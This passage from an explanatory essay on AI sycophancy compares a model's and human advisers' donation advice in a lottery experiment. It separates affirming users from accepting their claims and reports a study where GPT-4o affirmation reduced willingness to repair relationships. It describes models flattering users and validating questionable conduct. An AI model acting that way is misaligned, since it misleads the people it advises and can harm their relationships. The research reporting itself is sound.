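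The experiment also bears on the objection that a model may merely hold different moral views from people. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats, it named an amount in 64 percent of conversations, and those amounts averaged about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers' £36. It never openly challenged a participant's plan. A model that merely held different moral views would have urged participants to give more.

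A reluctance to criticise therefore remains when the human advisers are not Reddit commenters. However, these advisers were still strangers, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with the model's 525, which gave them fewer chances to affirm anything. Keeping lottery winnings is also not an offence, so the experiment doesn't show what either kind of adviser would say to someone who had behaved badly. The extra agreement didn't visibly change what people did. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

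### Affirming a person and accepting a claim

In an example from the *Science* study, a model rejects a user's claim but affirms the user. The user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies, "You did what's right for you." A test that counts how often a model gives in to a user's stated opinion would record resistance, while ELEPHANT would record validation. The reverse happens when a model accepts a correction to a date without praising the user. That the two behaviours can occur separately helps explain Gemini's opposite rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that changing the weights involved in following users' factual claims did not consistently reduce excessive praise.

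An ideal observer model can be used to calculate how far someone should revise their view of a factual claim. There is no such calculation for how often an adviser should reassure someone, because that depends on what the person needs and on the adviser's role. A friend comforting someone after a quarrel, a columnist answering a letter and a mediator hearing both sides should affirm people at different rates, so a single human average is a poor target for a chat assistant that may have to do all three jobs.

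A user's wishes can be relevant to advice, even though they are not evidence on a question of fact. If a user wants to keep most of a lottery prize, an adviser who takes that into account when recommending how much to give is not necessarily flattering them. In the lottery experiment, some of the model's shift from £97 to £37 may have been good advice of this kind. The human advisers' similar figure makes that more plausible, although they may have been accommodating too.

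The most useful baselines for affirmation are therefore people in the same role and the model's own verdict when someone else has done the same thing. Neither shows whether the advice helps, which requires measuring its effect on the person who receives it. In the *Science* study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Compared with those told they were unjustified, those told they were justified rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The study had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the affirmation and how much from the criticism. In a related experiment with written replies, affirmation had similar effects whether participants believed it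 came from a person or an AI system. A model that affirmed users only as often as their friends do could still make some of them less willing to apologise.
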